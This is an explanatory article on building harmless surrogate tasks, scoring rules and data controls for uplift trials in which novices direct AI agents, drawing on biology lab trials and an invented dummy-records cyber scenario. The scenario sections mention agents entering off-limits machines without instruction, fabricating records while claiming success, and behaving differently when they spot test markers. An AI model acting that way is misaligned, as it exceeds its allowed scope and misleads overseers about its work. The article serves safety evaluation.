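# Harmless Surrogate Tasks and Containment in Trials Where AI Agents Really Act

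## What an executed-action uplift trial is and why it needs harmless tasks

An uplift trial measures how much more people can achieve with an AI system than similar people can with ordinary tools, such as a search engine, reference documents and video tutorials. This difference is called uplift. The organisers randomly divide participants into groups called arms, set every arm the same task, and give only some arms access to the AI system. The control arm works with the ordinary tools. Much of the interest in these trials comes from the worry that a model might help an unskilled person carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. AI companies use the results when deciding which safeguards a model needs.

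Random assignment lets the organisers attribute a difference between the arms to the AI system. People who choose to use AI may be more motivated or better at computing than people who do not, and those differences would distort a simple comparison of the two groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for this kind of study, lists ways in which a nominally random trial can still fail. Control participants may secretly use a model, teammates may pass on what a model told them, or the developer may update the model partway through. Keeping control participants from using a model is hard now that search engines show AI-written summaries. The organisers of one laboratory trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), blocked language models for the control arm both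 on the participants' laptops and on the network.

Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. According to the guidelines, the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Security Institute ties it to harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the change from one model version to the next. The word also suggests that the result must be positive, but people with AI sometimes do no better, or slightly worse, than people without it.

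### From knowledge to execution

Many of the published studies assess only written work. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), non-experts wrote attack plans in four domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), some with a model and some with a search engine. Specialists who did not know which group had written a plan then scored it for accuracy, completeness and the likelihood that each stage would succeed. The study confirmed a material gain only for the radiological plans. Nobody tried to carry out the plans, so "likelihood of success" is an expert's opinion of a document. A person can fail to carry out a correct plan, and a plan can contain an error that shows up only when someone tries it in the lab.

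An executed action is a step that a person or an AI system carries out, rather than only describes or plans. Two large randomised trials have had people execute the steps with access to a chatbot. In a laboratory trial of 153 novices run by the non-profit Active Site, the chatbots had no significant effect on success across the core tasks, according to a February 2026 post by one of the trial's organisers on the site of METR, an AI evaluation group. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports mostly insignificant effects on complete attack chains in RAND's trial of 157 people.

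Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the transcripts from the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. A completion rate alone cannot show whether wrong advice or poor manual skill held the novices back. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, therefore recommends that evaluators separately measure information acquisition, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure.

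An AI agent changes the experiment more than a better chatbot would. A chatbot answers questions and leaves the person to do the rest. An agent is a model connected to tools, so it can run a command, read the result and choose the next command by itself. The tools can also be physical. *WetRobo* (2026) describes a kit in which a coding agent observes a laboratory, writes a program for a robot arm and runs it. The agent completed a task with the cap of a reagent bottle in two different laboratories without being trained for either one, though this task is far simpler than a biological protocol. An agent with an email account or a payment card can also write to people and order things.

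In an agent-assisted arm, where participants direct such a system, the trial measures execution along with knowledge, and much of the execution no longer depends on the participant's skill. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that OALABS researchers recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a compromised server. The attacker had often typed only vague requests and left the agent to work out the technical steps. The case shows that this division of labour already occurs in real crime, but it does not measure uplift, because nobody knows what the attacker would have managed with a search engine and older hacking tools.

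The second change is that the trial can now do harm. The worst product of a planning study is a dangerous document, which the organisers can lock away. When a novice works at a bench with a chatbot, the novice carries out every physical step and a supervisor can watch. But an agent acts quickly and may take steps the participant neither asked for nor understands. A scan aimed at the wrong address can reach a real company's computers, and a message to a supplier may place a real order.

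For these reasons the participants cannot attempt the target task, meaning the harmful task whose feasibility the trial is meant to inform. They instead perform a surrogate task, which many papers call a proxy, that is harmless but calls for similar skills. A surrogate closer to the target task gives better evidence about the threat but is also more dangerous. Consider an attack on a hospital's network. A written quiz on network security endangers nobody, but it gives little evidence of whether a novice with an agent could break in. Having the novice break into a faithful copy of the network gives much better evidence, but the novice will then have rehearsed a method, and the agent's logs will contain attack code, that might work on the original. The organisers can make the copy less faithful, but each change adds a reason to doubt that the result applies to the real network. Vaccaro, Song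 and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to score how similar two tasks are and to test whether results on one predict results on the other, but nobody can run that test for the most dangerous target tasks because it would require participants to attempt them.

### Three conditions and two ratios

Vaccaro and colleagues regard three conditions as the minimum for an uplift study. In the first, people work alone with the conventional tools they would normally have. In the second, the AI system does the task by itself. In the third, people work with the AI system, through the kind of interface they would meet outside the trial. The first and third give the uplift ratio:

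U = HAI / H

Here HAI is the performance of people with AI and H is the performance of people without it. A value of 1 means no uplift, and a value of 5 means that people did five times as well with AI. Because U has no unit, researchers can calculate it for completion rates, accuracy scores or pieces of work per hour, but a U of 3 on a quiz is not equivalent to a U of 3 at the laboratory bench.

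In an invented trial with 40 people in each arm, 6 people (15%) in the control arm and 18 (45%) in the agent-assisted arm complete the surrogate task. Then U = 45/15 = 3.0, and the difference is 30 percentage points. The result should include both figures because a rise from 1% to 3% would also give U = 3.0, but far fewer additional people would be able to do the task.

Forty people per arm are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. The 95% confidence interval for U in the invented trial runs from about 1.3 to 6.8, which is consistent with either a modest improvement or a very large one. Whether the trial has found uplift depends on the significance threshold. Fisher's exact test, a usual test for small samples, gives p ≈ 0.007, which is the probability of a gap at least this unlikely if the agent made no difference. Vaccaro and colleagues would accept anything below 0.05, because they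 consider missing a dangerous model worse than raising a false alarm. The randomised-trial guidelines set the threshold at 0.005 for a new causal claim, which the invented trial narrowly fails to meet. The 0.05 threshold seems better for deciding whether to add a safeguard, because an unneeded safeguard can be removed later. The stricter threshold suits a paper that claims to have settled the question.

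If nobody in the control arm completes the task, H is zero and U has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues write U = ∞ and treat it as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that AI has made possible something these users could not do before, which calls for the closest scrutiny. The flag is a sensible alarm but a poor measurement, because it would be raised whether one or 18 of 40 people with the agent completed the task. The difference in percentage points stays finite and distinguishes these cases, at 2.5 for one completion and 45 for 18. A score of zero out of 40 in the control arm also does not prove that novices cannot do the task, since it is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

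The AI-alone condition enters through a second ratio, which Vaccaro and colleagues call the synergy ratio:

S = HAI / max(H, AI)

The denominator of S is the success rate of the people alone or the AI system alone, whichever is higher. Suppose that the organisers of the invented trial also run the agent 40 times with no participant, and 20 runs succeed. U is still 3.0, but S = 45/50 = 0.9, so the participants added nothing and may have slightly lowered the success rate. If only 4 runs succeed (10%), people alone do better than the agent alone, at 15%, and S = 45/15 = 3.0. The participants then contributed something the agent lacked, perhaps by noticing that it was stuck, and the uplift will depend on who is using the agent. The first result is more alarming, even though U is the same, because anyone able to install the agent and give it an instruction would then be a possible attacker.

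Even chatbots can produce the first pattern. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with or without access to several leading models. Their headline figure is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but this is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success instead of the rates. Accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, so U was about 3.4. (The odds ratio in the invented trial would be 4.6.) On one test of knowledge about human pathogens, novices scored 0.104 without models and 0.413 with them, a U of about 4. The models alone averaged 0.411, so S was almost exactly 1. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 0.253, about half the 0.492 that the models scored alone.

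The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, on which novices with models scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that a person helps on less structured problems. The evidence is weaker than the scores suggest, because some participants found the exam's questions online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on it early.

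A person still has to act on a chatbot's answer, but an agent can do that part too, which is why the AI-alone condition matters most here. After the RAND trial, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to a coding agent, which solved each of them in under an hour with little guidance. The agent also ran on newer models than the participants had used, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from agency alone. But a trial that had put novices in charge of that agent and reported only U would have credited them with work they hardly did.

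"AI alone" needs a definition before the trial begins, because people are still involved in those runs. Someone writes the first instruction, and in the RAND re-test a person also stepped in when a process hung. If the organisers restart a stuck agent in the AI-alone runs but novices have to notice the problem themselves, the comparison is unfair to the novices. In a laboratory without robots, the condition may add no information, since an agent that cannot hold a pipette scores zero, the denominator falls back to H, and S equals U. The condition is easy to add in computer tasks. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) ran autonomous agents on the same challenges that people with AI assistants were attempting in a 24-hour contest.

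### How little evidence there is

As of autumn 2026, there appears to be no published randomised trial in which novices direct an AI agent on a surrogate for a biological, chemical or cyber attack, though companies and government institutes may have run one privately. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine earlier public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks, with reported values of U between 0.94 and 2.5, but six of these asked people to write plans, do research or answer questions. Four of the nine do not report how many people took part, and only one has released its data.

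Several studies come close to an executed-action uplift trial, but each lacks a different part. Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed a novice who used an agent framework to start hacking exercises and concluded that it lowered the initial barriers, but this is a case study with no random assignment. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, compared human-directed, autonomous and hybrid use of AI in hacking competitions, but the classroom entrants designed their own agents, so a good score may reflect the student's ability. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 47 people with programming experience for their coding tasks, some of which they label "agentic", but that label describes the benchmark's format, and all the work stayed on the computer.

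Together, the two RAND studies come closest to an executed-action uplift trial. On one set of challenges, they provide results for people alone, for people with a chatbot and, roughly, for an agent alone. Neither study has an arm in which novices direct the agent.

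## Choosing a harmless task that still tests the dangerous skill

To design a surrogate task, organisers start with a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what resources they have and what they want to achieve. The organisers then split the attack into steps, identify the ones that would stop a novice, and build harmless counterparts for those. If they start instead from a convenient task, such as a teaching exercise or an old hacking puzzle, they may measure a skill that attackers already have.

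A useful threat model is specific. Gupta and colleagues gave participants in their planning study a one-page profile of an invented attacker with a fixed target, budget and aim. The attacker was a lone extremist with $7,500 in the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, and a smuggler with $75,000 in the nuclear scenario. The researchers also set a minimum and maximum level of knowledge for participants. In the chemical domain, participants needed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but could not have completed a major or minor in it. These details help settle later design questions. For example, a surrogate task for an attacker with $7,500 should not require equipment that costs $100,000.

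The reason for concentrating on the steps that stop a novice is arithmetical. Suppose that a pathway has four steps, and that 90%, 80%, 10% and 70% of the novices who reach each step get past it. The share who complete the whole pathway is then

P = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7 ≈ 0.05

An agent that made the first step certain would raise P only to about 0.056 (an uplift ratio of 1.1), whereas one that made the third step certain would raise it to about 0.50 (a ratio of 10). Even the most capable agent could therefore not show a large uplift on a surrogate for the first step. Aguirre and colleagues likewise recommend measuring the bottleneck tasks, where a small gain could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

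The organisers seldom know these rates in advance, and expert opinion is an unreliable substitute. In the laboratory trial that Active Site reports in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the organisers expected growing human cells to be hard because people usually learn it beside a mentor, yet more than half of the control arm managed it. Pilot runs with real novices are slower but give better information. Some of these runs should include the agent, because it can change which step is hardest. If the agent handles all the computer work in an attack, the novice may instead fail at something as ordinary as receiving a payment without getting caught.

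### The five criteria of the Los Alamos group

The fullest published advice on picking a task comes from *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The researchers asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to insert a supplied piece of DNA into bacteria and get them to produce a precursor of insulin. Half had a chatbot and the internet, and half had only the internet. The researchers concluded that a good task is safe, resolving, representative, segmented and objective, in that order of importance.

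Under the researchers' strict safety standard, participants may not handle anything hazardous, and no probable failure of the procedure may create a hazard. This rules out using two harmless substances that become dangerous when mixed, even if the instructions never call for mixing them, because a novice might mix them by mistake. The researchers also want observers present at all times and recommend formal ethics board review even where the law does not require it.

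This reading is harder to satisfy when an agent acts, because an agent can try many more things in an hour than a person can, so more of the possible failures become probable. If the agent can reach a certain server, the organisers should assume that it eventually will, even if they have told it to leave the server alone.

Resolution is how well a task can show uplift. Romero-Severson and colleagues call a task highly resolving when few or no people in the control arm can complete it. If 80% of the control arm succeed, the uplift ratio U cannot exceed 1.25, even if everyone with AI succeeds. Their own task had low resolution, since three of the five people without AI completed it within two attempts, although staff had helped those who got stuck.

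Their definition covers only tasks that are too easy, but a task that is too hard also hides uplift. Suppose each arm has 40 people and the agent triples the odds of success. If half of the control arm succeed, the expected numbers of successes are 20 without the agent and 30 with it. At a control rate of 15%, they are 6 and about 14. At 2% they are roughly 1 and 2, and at 90% they are 36 and between 38 and 39. Nobody could tell either of these last two gaps from chance. A control rate near zero is useful only if the organisers have good reason to expect many successes with the agent.

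Whether a task can reveal differences in skill also depends on the AI system being tested. In RAND's trial, nearly everyone failed the harder attack chains with or without a chatbot, so those tasks could not show whether the chatbot helped. Novices directing the coding agent that Sperisen and colleagues later tested would probably have clearly outperformed the control arm, but the tasks would then have been too easy to show which of two such agents is more dangerous. Organisers therefore need to pilot the task again for each new generation of agents.

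A representative task resembles something an attacker would do under the chosen threat model. A procedure that needs expensive software, for example, is not representative if the assumed attacker is a lone amateur. Measured uplift could also differ between two laboratories just because the model describes only one laboratory's machines correctly. During preparation for the Los Alamos pilot, an earlier version of the chatbot repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on devices that had none.

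In a segmented task, a participant who fails one part can still attempt the next. This shows where people fail and provides enough attempts at the later parts to analyse. But in the Los Alamos task, each of the three days depended on the day before. Only one of the five control participants reached the third day on the first attempt, so the researchers learned almost nothing about how people without AI handle that stage.

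Objectivity means relying as little as possible on an observer's judgement, so a measured quantity is better than a note that the yield was "high". In the pilot, for example, seven of the ten participants eventually completed all the steps, but mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, did not confirm the intended protein in two of the seven samples. Romero-Severson and colleagues apply the same rule to behaviour, saying that observers should write down what a participant typed or did and avoid guessing what the participant was thinking.

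These criteria conflict. Safety ranks above representativeness, so the organisers have to accept a less representative task and then estimate what they have lost. Segmentation also makes a task less representative, because someone who receives a working starting point for each part never has to recover from mistakes made in earlier parts, whereas a real attacker would.

Resolution and representativeness are hard to combine too. Romero-Severson and colleagues expect that finding a task with both would take an immense number of trial runs. They suggest choosing a task that fits the threat model, then making it harder with a time limit, missing reagents or mislabelled samples. The time limit seems the best of these. Mislabelling makes a mix-up probable, so under the strict reading of safety every possible mix-up must be harmless. Mislabelling also tests whether people can detect sabotage, a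 useful skill but perhaps not the one in the threat model.

### Ways of removing the hazard

Once the organisers know which steps they want to test, they have six main ways to make them harmless.

| Method | Example | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute the material | Participants make a non-toxic compound in place of a toxin | The substitute may be easier to buy, handle or store, and a model may answer questions that it would refuse about the real material |
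| Replace the harmful object with a marker | A planted file stands for trade secrets, or a reporter protein for a harmful one | Participants know what to look for, and the marker cannot show that the real object would have worked |
| Make the steps discontinuous | The product of one step is useless in the next | Nobody has to join the steps, so errors do not accumulate |
| Stop before the last step | Participants copy records but do not sell them | The missing step may be the one that stops real attackers |
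| Stage the victim | An invented firm or a consenting volunteer is the target | A volunteer may expect the attack, and an invented firm has no real staff or customers |
| Simulate the step | Participants plan an experiment on a computer | The simulation contains only the difficulties that its designers included |

Substitution usually preserves more of the physical skill than other methods. Romero-Severson and colleagues give the example of an attacker who needs a minimum amount of a purified toxin. The organisers could instead measure how much of a harmless compound a participant produces, which preserves both the handwork and a numerical result. But the substitute must be difficult at the same steps as the original, and establishing that may require an expert in the dangerous procedure.

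A marker is easy to score, but it can be harder to interpret what the result shows about the dangerous skill. A reporter protein is one that researchers can detect easily, for example because it glows. Its presence shows that the cells followed the inserted instructions, but not that they would have produced a different, more difficult protein. Similarly, taking a planted file does not show that an agent could work out which of a real company's 10,000 files are worth stealing.

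Discontinuity between tasks helps most with the strict rule on safety, because it protects against participants who combine materials they should keep apart. Active Site used unrelated harmless materials in its separate tasks for this reason. Its organisers acknowledge that participants never joined the steps into one workflow, and that the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. A high score in such a trial would show that novices can perform the individual steps, which is weaker evidence than completing the whole workflow.

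Stopping before the last step is easy and often unavoidable. In the most extreme case, participants stop once they have a plan, as in the study by Gupta and colleagues. The researchers think the resulting artificiality cannot be removed, since nobody may carry out such plans outside a controlled sandbox, and they call for better proxy measures to narrow the gap between planning and execution.

How much a trial loses by using simulation depends on the field. Scale Labs, which ran the computer-based novice study by Zhang and colleagues with the biosecurity group SecureBio, explains that staying out of the laboratory limited the possible harm, because participants would still have to turn their knowledge into real-world action. But an executed-action trial is supposed to measure that step, and Zhang and colleagues describe the transfer to a physical laboratory as an open question. Simulation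 loses much less in a cyber trial, because a copied server can run the same software as the original, with the same flaws.

Most designs combine several methods. The organisers should write down how each one departs from reality, because two small departures can add up to a large one. In a task about guessing passwords, a staged victim with no staff may be acceptable, and so may stopping before the data leave the network. But a design that does both can't be used to find out whether anybody would have noticed the theft.

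### Worked example: dummy records in a small firm

Suppose the organisers want to know whether an agent helps a novice steal customer records from a small firm. The details of this example are invented, and the nearest published counterpart is RAND's attack chains. The attacker works alone and has no security training, only a laptop, an ordinary subscription to a coding agent and a free weekend. The attacker wants to copy the records and sell them. The firm has 20 employees, one file server and nobody in charge of security.

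The pathway has five steps: get into the network, find the server with the records, gain permission to read them, copy them, and sell them. Aguirre and colleagues report that novices gained most from AI on the opening questions of the attack chains, so the organisers keep the entry step even though an expert would find it trivial. They drop the sale because it would require a buyer. The trial can therefore show whether novices can take the records, but not whether they could profit from them.

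Each participant works on a private copy of the firm's network with no outside connection. The server holds 500 invented customer records with phone numbers that don't connect to anyone. Every record contains a random code that differs between participants' copies. The codes let a script check what a participant has taken. They also prevent people from passing on answers, a problem listed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations. No file name contains "dummy" or "test", since an agent that reads such a word may treat the job as an exercise.

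The organisers rebuild the network after every run. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model save time and money by using progress that another model had left on a target. If this happened in a trial, one participant would get credit for another's work.

A participant succeeds by submitting the codes of at least 450 of the 500 records within eight hours, the time people had for the RAND challenges. The organisers set this threshold before the first run. They count the submitted codes and ignore what the participant or the agent claims, because an agent can report a success that never happened.

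The organisers score partial progress from 0 to 4. Stage 1 is entering the network, stage 2 is finding the right server, stage 3 is reading one record, and stage 4 is taking 450 records. A code placed at each stage proves that the participant got there. Anyone who spends two hours on a stage without completing it receives a working starting point for the next one, so that everybody attempts every stage. The organisers mark all later results as assisted and leave them out of the main success rate, because otherwise the help would make the result unclear, as it did at Los Alamos.

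Out-of-scope actions need a separate score. The rules list the machines that the participant and the agent may touch. Another machine on the isolated network appears to belong to the firm's accountant and is off limits. The organisers log three levels of violation: contacting the machine, entering it, and altering anything on it. They also note whether the participant asked for the action or the agent took it without an instruction.

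Subtracting points for a violation would confuse how capable the agent is with how well it stays within its instructions. A real thief would ignore the boundary, so a participant that reaches the records through the accountant's machine has still demonstrated a dangerous capability. The organisers should report one success rate for runs that stayed in scope and another for success by any route. Four invented participants illustrate this.

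| Participant | Codes submitted | Furthest stage without help | Out-of-scope action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control arm, A | 480, after help at stage 2 | 1 | None | No success; stages 3 and 4 count as assisted |
| Agent-assisted arm, B | 500 | 4 | None | Success in scope |
| Agent-assisted arm, C | 500 | 4 | Entry, without an instruction | Success by any route only |
| Agent-assisted arm, D | 500, all false | 2 | Contact, at the participant's request | No success |

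Participant D's agent made up the records. A judge who looked only at the submitted file might have counted it as a complete theft.

Payment can affect these scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests an hourly rate suited to participants' skill, possibly with bonuses for reaching milestones. A bonus for each stage code would give people in the control arm a reason to continue after several frustrating hours, which makes the comparison fairer. But it would also reward participants who ignore the boundary, so the organisers might pay it only for stages reached within it.

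Only pilot runs can show whether the task has enough resolution. If the agent takes the records every time, the organisers could add a defender who looks for intruders and shuts them out, as Sperisen and colleagues recommend for future evaluations. For a bank, a defender would make the task harder and more realistic. But the firm in this example has nobody watching its network, so adding a defender would improve resolution while making the task less representative. Removing the easiest way in would be better, since even a small firm may install its updates.

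### Skills and records that remain afterwards

Even when a task harms nobody, participants keep what they learn from it. The novice in Schachner's case study took up offensive security through hacking exercises designed to be harmless. Aguirre and colleagues interpret the early gains in the RAND trial as a mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. These gains mean that some participants left the trial better prepared to attack a computer than when they arrived.

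The risk of teaching participants a skill depends on what they can already learn elsewhere. Active Site gave each participant up to 156 hours in an equipped laboratory, and half of them had models without the usual safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers. The laboratory skills involved probably added little risk, because universities teach similar basic techniques to large numbers of students every year and half of the participants already studied or worked in biological fields. An agent-assisted arm teaches the less common skills of directing an agent through an attack and continuing when it refuses. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages.

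The logs may be a greater danger than the skills, because anyone can copy them. The log of an agent's successful run contains every command in the right order, so somebody could adapt it to a real target or use it to train another agent. But the organisers need logs to find out why people succeeded and whether the agent left its permitted area.

Screening reduces the chance that a participant will misuse what the trial teaches, but published trials screen differently. Active Site's eligibility rules covered age, availability, English, prior experience and willingness to follow safety rules, but did not mention background checks. Gupta and colleagues asked registrants about citizenship and about military and organisational affiliations, and checked every registration by hand, though mainly to identify non-experts. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited co-workers from their own laboratory,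 whose employer already knew them.

Stricter screening makes the participants less like the attacker in the threat model. A person who passes a background check and has a steady job may be more patient and better educated than the attacker, or less determined. Screening also slows recruitment and leaves the organisers with sensitive personal data. It is reasonable to base the level of screening on how much participants will learn beyond what public courses teach. A trial that uses a well-known teaching exercise needs little screening, but more is needed if novices get an agent without safeguards and many hours of practice in breaking into networks.

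Restricting the data lowers the risk from logs, but it makes errors harder to find. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that funders require researchers to deposit their data in secure repositories, where approved people can examine them. Access of this kind has scientific value. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans read transcripts from the Active Site trial and discovered how often the models had given wrong advice. Locking a log away completely protects the public from misuse, but it also prevents outsiders from criticising a badly run trial.

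The organisers can still publish a good deal without the logs. Zhang and colleagues left out operational detail but reported combined results, arguing that hiding the capability's existence would delay safeguards. In the dummy-records trial, the organisers could release the number of people who reached each stage, the scoring rules and the analysis code. They would hold back the commands, the exact flaws in the servers and the wording of successful requests to the agent. Other researchers could then check the statistics but would have to ask for access to rebuild the trial.

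Someone other than the organisers should decide where to draw this line. Active Site had an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, each had a representative on the board. This brings in useful expertise, but such a board could also hold back a result that embarrasses the companies. Active Site had publicly registered its trial beforehand, so outsiders would have noticed if the results had never appeared.

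Preregistration means recording the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, so that researchers cannot quietly change them after seeing the results. A public plan for an uplift trial may disclose too much, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose a secure preregistration track hosted by national bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Researchers would deposit the plan in a controlled-access repository, and independent reviewers would examine the methods before data collection began. Authorised auditors could later compare the results with the plan.

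Active Site's public registration suggests that many surrogate trials can be described openly. The surrogate is harmless by design, so describing it usually reveals little sensitive information. The argument for choosing it is more sensitive, because it shows which steps of a real attack stop novices and how closely the surrogate imitates them. Researchers could publish the task, the outcomes and the analysis, and send only that argument through the secure track.

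The secure track would also rely on trust in the host rather than on public scrutiny. The UK institute commissioned the RAND trial, so it could end up reviewing studies it had paid for. Reviewers from another country's institute would reduce this conflict. The organisers could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the sealed plan, a short code that changes if anyone alters the plan. Outsiders could not read the plan from the fingerprint, but if the host later released the plan, they could check that it had not been changed.

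## Biological and chemical stand-in procedures in a real laboratory

Molecular biology suits surrogate tasks because work with harmless organisms uses many of the same basic techniques as work with dangerous ones. The trials published so far show how to build, review and score laboratory tasks, but they gave participants chatbots, so they don't show how much an agent would add.

### How Active Site built its trial

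Active Site ran its trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 26 June and 22 August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. About four in five participants were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to an internet arm and 77 to a chatbot arm, which had the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before the assignment, everyone took the same four-hour course in using language models, so that training would not differ between the arms.

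The five tasks together resemble reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants first had to measure out tiny volumes of a dye accurately. They then had to complete three tasks that the organisers called the core sequence: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA into two plasmids (small circles of DNA), and producing a harmless virus in cells. The last task was to measure the amount of an RNA in a sample.

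Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They chose their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones and could try as often as they liked. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, this setup was meant to imitate a novice learning laboratory skills without anyone's help.

The organisers chose materials that would stay harmless even if a participant made mistakes. The human cells had tested negative for human pathogens, the bacteria were a laboratory strain that does not cause disease, and the virus cannot reproduce by itself. The virus carried the gene for a glowing protein so that staff could see whether cells had taken up the DNA.

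The organisers also made the tasks discontinuous. Participants could start the virus task only after growing cells successfully, but the organisers supplied ready-made DNA for it, so nobody used the plasmids from the cloning task. The RNA in the last task was unrelated to the virus.

The staff who scored the samples did not know which arm had produced them. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed those from both arms before scoring. The couriers knew the assignments but took no part in the design, scoring or analysis. A trial with an agent-assisted arm could use the same method, since scorers cannot tell from a tube whether a person or a robot filled it.

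### Ethics review, biosafety review and cost

Active Site obtained approval from an institutional review board, which protects research participants, and an institutional biosafety committee, which examines the risk from the organisms. The review board approved the protocol and every later amendment, and all participants gave written consent. The trial needed both committees because participants can accept risks only for themselves, not for people outside the building. The funders and the advisory board that later authorised publication also advised on the design, though the funders had no authority over it.

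All participants completed safety training online and in person before they began. Anyone who could not finish it, or who refused to follow the safety rules, was ineligible. Trained safety officers watched the laboratory throughout the trial, but staff gave no technical instruction. Keeping supervision separate from instruction matters for the result as well as for safety, because an observer who explains a technique changes what the trial measures.

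The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. The organiser who wrote the post on METR's site compares this with two well-known biology benchmarks, which cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. He considers staff a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. AI companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out while the trial ran. He therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the faster benchmarks.

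Most of the costs are fixed, so giving the same participants another model adds little. An agent-assisted arm would cost more because it would need its own participants, and perhaps its own robots.

### What the participants achieved

The table gives the share of people in each arm who met the final standard for each task. U, the uplift ratio, is the chatbot arm's rate divided by the internet arm's.

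| Task | Internet arm | Chatbot arm | U (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Whole core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

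The organisers had chosen completion of the core sequence as the main outcome in advance. Five people in the internet arm and four in the chatbot arm completed it, so one more success in the chatbot arm would have made the two arms' results almost equal.

The clearest sign of uplift came from growing cells. The chatbot arm succeeded about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02) and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in success rates was larger, 79.7% against 62.5% (p = 0.025). I would give this comparison less weight because it excludes people who dropped out, and because the organisers tested several tasks without tightening the threshold.

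After seeing how few people had succeeded, the organisers fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. The model assumes that the tasks are related and that some people are more able than others overall, so results on one task affect the estimates for the others. For a typical task of this kind, it gives a U of about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that U is above 1. For the core sequence it gives 1.32, even though the raw figure is 0.79, because the results for the separate tasks outweigh those of the nine people who completed the whole sequence. The estimate is plausible, but the organisers had not planned this analysis.

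The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The chatbot arm was ahead on 21 of them, all except the final step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17 steps, with the same exception.) This is weaker evidence than leads in 21 of 22 independent comparisons, because anyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones. If chatbots helped a few more people start a task, that alone could put the chatbot arm ahead at several later steps.

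The way people used the chatbots may explain part of the modest effect. They averaged 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a photograph. Both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource. When assembling DNA, the chatbot arm submitted its first request for materials sooner than the internet arm but was no faster to request the right ones, because the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents. People who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells.

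### A task that was too hard for its sample size

The organisers chose their sample size assuming that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the chatbot arm would complete the core sequence. In a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates of 12% and 27%, but these were still much too high.

The error arose in the planning assumptions for DNA assembly and virus production. For the internet arm, the organisers had assumed success rates of 53% for growing cells, 58.5% for assembling DNA and 42% for producing the virus. The actual rates for the last two tasks were each less than a third of the assumed rate. The assumption for growing cells was almost exactly right, although the organisers write that cell culture went much better than anticipated.

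With so few successes, the trial had limited ability to detect an effect of the chatbots. The organisers calculated that a trial of this size had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of completing the core sequence, which would raise the rate from about 7% to about 17%. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The standard formula for comparing two proportions shows how many people such a trial would need:

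n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

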